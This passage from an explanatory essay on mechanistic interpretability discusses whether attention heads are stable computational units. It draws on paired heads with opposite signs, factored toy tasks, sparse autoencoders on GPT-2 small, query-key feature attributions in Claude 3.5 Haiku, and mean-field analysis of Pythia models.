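With $x=0.1$, $\zeta$ is 0.7 and old evidence fades, which one head can handle by attending less to older tokens. With $x=0.5$, $\zeta$ is −0.5 and the process never stays in the same state. A token that suggested state A one step ago is now evidence against A, while the same token two steps ago is evidence for A, because the process has had time to return. The weights have to alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative.

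Piotrowski and colleagues found that a model with one head only partly tracked the states in such cases and made worse predictions. A model with two heads learned the predicted solution. Its heads wrote in opposite directions for the same token, so one added evidence and the other subtracted it.

But the sum doesn't determine what each head does. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the positive head writes a token's vector and the negative head writes its opposite. The current token's embedding supplies the rest of that token's effect.

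| Steps back | Net weight needed | Tidy pair, positive | Tidy pair, negative | Untidy pair, positive | Untidy pair, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.275 |

Among earlier tokens, one tidy head attends only to even distances and the other only to odd ones. The untidy positive head attends a little to everything, and no sensible rule explains its pattern. Yet subtracting the negative column from the positive one gives the same net weights for both pairs. Adding the same amount to both heads' attention at any position leaves the net weights unchanged, as long as each head's weights stay non-negative and still add up to 1.

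Suppose a model behaves like the tidy pair on one prompt and the untidy pair on another. Direct attribution would score each head differently on the two prompts, and removing one head would have different effects. A researcher could easily conclude that the heads had changed their roles, although the model had computed the same thing both times.

### A task with known factors

In a language model, nobody knows the correct computation in advance, so it is hard to tell an untidy pair of heads from two heads that each have several roles. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids this problem by using sequences built from several independent hidden processes, or factors.

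Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, had already shown how transformers represent such sequences. They ran five hidden processes in parallel and combined the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens. Nothing about a token reveals which outputs it stands for. Tracking every combination of states would require 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would require only 10. In a trained four-layer transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream, and the processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. Larger models with enough room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

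The model's representation is therefore close to modular, but the ICML study found that its heads are not necessarily modular. The task fixes only the total that all heads write for each factor. A head may specialise in one factor, share one factor with other heads, or handle several factors at once. The outcome depends on the number of heads, the course of training and the process's eigenvalues, numbers like $\zeta$ that determine how evidence fades.

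The earlier example helps explain the dependence on eigenvalues. A factor with a negative $\zeta$ needs at least two heads. Two factors with the same positive $\zeta$ need the same attention pattern, so one head could plausibly serve both by writing into both subspaces.

To recover the computation, the study introduces effective subspace attention, which combines the heads' attention patterns with what their outputs add to a factor's subspace. A simple version of such a quantity would be

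$$E^{(k)}_{i,j}=\sum_h a^{h}_{i,j}\,g^{h}_{k}$$

where $a^h_{i,j}$ is head $h$'s attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and $g^h_k$ measures how strongly, and with which sign, the head's output moves the estimate of factor $k$. For both pairs in the table, $g$ is +1 for the positive head and −1 for the negative one, so $E$ equals the net weights needed.

This is the clearest case where replacing the head with a better unit makes the apparent variation disappear. It also shows that computations can share heads but use separate directions. But the method requires knowing each factor's subspace, and the researchers knew what to look for because they had built the task. For indirect object identification (IOI) or negation, someone would first have to find the subspaces.

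### Evidence from less controlled settings

In attention superposition, a layer performs more operations than it has heads. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a one-layer model that solves its task perfectly with two heads, although the right output depends on several tokens. The model copies different information from a token depending on other tokens, even though the copying head doesn't attend to those other tokens. This works because the heads' outputs interfere with each other.

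How common such sharing appears to be depends on how one divides the layer. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces a layer's heads with a larger number of simpler learned attention units, only a few of which are active at a time. About 25% of these units corresponded to several of the original heads. Sharing therefore seems fairly common, though most units probably belong mainly to one head, as induction usually does.

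*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into simpler parts. Most parts of the query and key matrices had some weight in every head of the layer, and none belonged to a single head. The paper rightly calls this weak evidence, because the method lets each part span all heads by default, and a small weight in a head may not affect what the model does.

A head can also be too coarse a unit. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) use singular value decomposition to split heads into perpendicular directions, and argue that one head can contain several independent computations. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) use similar directions to place heads in a continuous space, where heads that respond to similar inputs lie close together. These positions replace labels such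 as "induction head", so a head doesn't have to fit one category. But a head's position is computed from its weights and is the same for every prompt, so it can't show which of the head's directions matter for a particular task.

### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for units that cross head boundaries. Kissane and colleagues trained them on GPT-2 small and a few other models. For each layer, they took every head's attention-weighted sum of value vectors, before the output matrix $W_O$, and joined these into one long vector $z$. The autoencoder rewrites this vector as

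$$z=\sum_i f_i\,d_i+b+\varepsilon$$

Here $d_i$ is a feature's fixed direction, $f_i\ge 0$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. In GPT-2 small, an average of 3 to 21 features were active at a time, depending on the layer.

Since $z$ keeps the heads side by side, each feature direction also splits into one slice $d_{i,h}$ per head. The length of a slice indicates how much of the feature comes from that head:

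$$\text{share}_{i,h}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,h}\rVert}{\sum_{h'}\lVert d_{i,h'}\rVert}$$

If a feature's slices in three heads have lengths 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, its share in the first head is 60%. In GPT-2 small, the largest share any feature has in L7H9 is only about half.

The team used these shares to estimate that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's heads have several unrelated roles. They inspected the ten features with the largest shares in each of the 144 heads, and all ten seemed related in only 14 heads. One head with several roles is L10H2, a backup name mover in IOI, whose features included copying numbers and completing web addresses. Zeroing it hurt predictions on test prompts for both behaviours much more than zeroing other heads in its layer did.

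The estimate depends heavily on what counts as "unrelated". All ten features for L5H10 promote words that fit the topic of the text, but the topics differ, so the team counted the head as polysemantic. One could just as well say that its single role is to promote words that fit the context. The method could also miss polysemantic heads, because a head whose top ten features look alike may have other roles among its lower-ranked features.

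### Two induction heads in the same layer

The features were more useful for explaining why layer 5 of GPT-2 small needs more than one induction head. Many of L5H1's features were active only when a sequence of at least two tokens was repeated, while L5H5's usually needed just one repeated token.

The team then tested this difference without the autoencoder. They altered passages that contained a long match so that only one token still matched. L5H1's average attention to the token that induction would copy fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's stayed at about 0.45. On repeated random tokens, L5H1's direct contribution to the right answer rose sharply as the match grew longer, but L5H5's hardly changed.

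This helps explain why L5H5 belongs to the IOI circuit and L5H1 doesn't. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the name "John" recurs, but it follows "When" the first time and a comma the second, so there is no match for a head that requires two matching tokens in a row. L5H1's contribution can therefore be large on repeated text and small on IOI while its rule stays the same.

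Some findings from an autoencoder deserve less confidence than others, because $\varepsilon$ can contain something important. Kissane and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance remained when they replaced a layer's $z$ with its reconstruction, on a scale where zeroing $z$ scores 0% and leaving it unchanged scores 100%. The results ranged from 76% in layer 8 to 99% in layer 0. Suppose zeroing a layer's $z$ raises the prediction loss from 3.0 to 3.5. At a score of 76%, the reconstruction raises it to 3.12. The missing 24% might be spread evenly over all text or fall mostly on one task, and an average over ordinary text doesn't show which.

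Kissane and colleagues rated about 80% of the GPT-2 small features they sampled as interpretable, but they did the rating themselves and sampled only 30 features per layer. The features also describe only the heads' output. When the researchers traced a feature back to earlier tokens, they took the attention pattern as given and did not explain why it arose.

### Why a head attends where it does

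Query-key attributions address that question. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use autoencoders on the residual stream to write the vectors at two positions as sums of features. If feature $i$ has strength $\alpha_i$ and direction $u_i$ at the attending position $d$, and feature $j$ has strength $\beta_j$ and direction $u_j$ at the attended position $s$, then the attention score before the softmax is

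$$x_d^{\top}\Omega x_s=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\,\beta_j\;u_i^{\top}\Omega\,u_j+\text{bias terms}+\text{error terms}$$

where $\Omega=W_QW_K^{\top}$ as before. Each term in the sum shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. ACC++, the method that found different signals under different IOI templates, splits the same score by the components that wrote to the stream and needs no trained features.

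Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads responsible combined two rules, attending to any name and more strongly to names of aunts and uncles. When the team removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

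Getting this result required changing 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Less than half as many were needed when the attention of all the other heads was frozen, which suggests self-repair. So although the rule is easy to state, many heads apply it.

On a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), the relevant heads responded to features for "opposite" at the end of the prompt. When those features were suppressed, the model gave near-synonyms of "petit". Unlike a label such as "antonym head", the feature pair in this example predicts when the heads help with antonyms and what happens if the signal is missing.

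Query-key attributions explain the score of one position, but attention depends on the scores of all positions. Suppose a head gives two words scores of 4 and 6. After the softmax, the first word gets 12% of the attention. If the second word's score drops to 2, the first word's attention rises to 88%, even though the feature pairs behind its own score haven't changed. Kamath and colleagues list the scores and their terms for every position, but a person still has to find which other position's score mattered. Many current models also encode position by rotating the queries and keys, and the features alone don't capture that effect.

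### Induction on meanings and sounds

Luger and colleagues built their HeadVis tool around the same kind of attribution and used it to examine heads across a broad sample of text. Their findings on induction are the best example of a finer description that unifies behaviours instead of adding more.

In the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5, some induction heads don't require an exact copy of the current token to find a match. Luger and colleagues found heads that match a word with its translation, its antonym, or a related family term, such as "aunt" with "uncle". One head matched rhymes in verse. It attended from "gleam" at the end of a line to the line break after "dream". The main term in its attention score paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

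The rhyme head copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would, but its match was looser. Studies of translation and poetry might give such heads different names, even though both kinds find an earlier position that matches some feature and then copy what follows. This shared rule doesn't show that a single head performs all these matches, because Luger and colleagues attribute them to several heads.

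The features can also help distinguish one broad role from several narrow ones. The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions seemed to have one general role, because its key matrix maps different markers of relevant content to similar directions. When the researchers ran the same check on a feature involved in another head's attention between the two parts of a year, all the closest features were about years, which fits a separate, narrow role.

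The weights also show how one head attends between places that don't belong together. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have somewhat similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices are applied, the average falls to −0.47, which makes the head less likely to attend between them. For countries and cities in other countries, it is close to zero. But some of the examples that activated the head most had no mismatched places or didn't involve places at all.

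### Average behaviour and deviations from it

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, by Adler, Byers and Crovella, doesn't need trained features. It predicts a head's output from how the head treats each kind of token on average, and then measures how far the actual output departs from the prediction. Let $p_i$ be the head's attention to token $i$ and $v_i$ what it takes from that token, with $\bar p_i$ and $\bar v_i$ as the values expected from the averages. The departure then splits exactly into two parts:

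$$\sum_i p_iv_i-\sum_i\bar p_i\bar v_i=\sum_i(p_i-\bar p_i)\,\bar v_i+\sum_i p_i\,(v_i-\bar v_i)$$

The first sum on the right is unusual attention. The second is unusual content, such as what earlier layers have added at a token because of its context.

Early in training, the averages account for nearly all of what the heads contribute. In Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, replacing every head's output with the prediction from its averages left the loss on real text unchanged at this stage. The replacement started to increase the loss at about the time induction appeared. In fully trained models, heads known for learning from the prompt were among those that departed most from their averages. These departures also worked as function vectors. Choosing heads by the size of their departures worked about as well as the usual causal search and took only one forward pass.

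A head can depart from its average without changing its role, so the average part shouldn't be equated with a stable role. Suppose that a name mover at the word "to" gives "Mary" 0.1 of its attention on average over a large body of text. In an IOI prompt, it gives "Mary" 0.6 when that name is the answer and 0.02 when it is the name to avoid. Both count as departures, and the first is large, but the head is following one rule throughout. The method measures how much of the head's contribution depends on context and whether that dependence enters through attention or content, but it doesn't identify the rule.

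### Stability depends on the rule as well as the unit

Units smaller than heads don't necessarily behave more consistently across tasks, and studying them has revealed variation that a list of heads hides. Neuron and feature circuits are more task-specific than circuits of whole heads, but few of their units recur from one example to the next. The signals that ACC++ finds also vary between templates that use the same heads.

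In the examples where a head has a stable role, researchers also found a rule that connects the head's inputs to its attention and output and predicts when it will contribute. The rule that L5H1 needs at least two matching tokens predicts this for repeated text and IOI, and effective subspace attention predicts it exactly for artificial sequences. Most of the features and attributions come from examples that researchers explained after seeing what the head did, which is a weaker test than predicting it.

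A harder test would start with a head that seems to reverse its role, such as L11H4 in Pythia-410M, which opposes the right label on rule-learning prompts and supports the right answer on antonyms. Researchers could work out the head's rule from feature pairs on one task, then predict its attention and output on the other before measuring them. They would also have to report reconstruction error separately for each task, because if the autoencoder misses 5% of the head's output on antonyms and 40% on rule learning, an apparent change of role could come from the part it missed.
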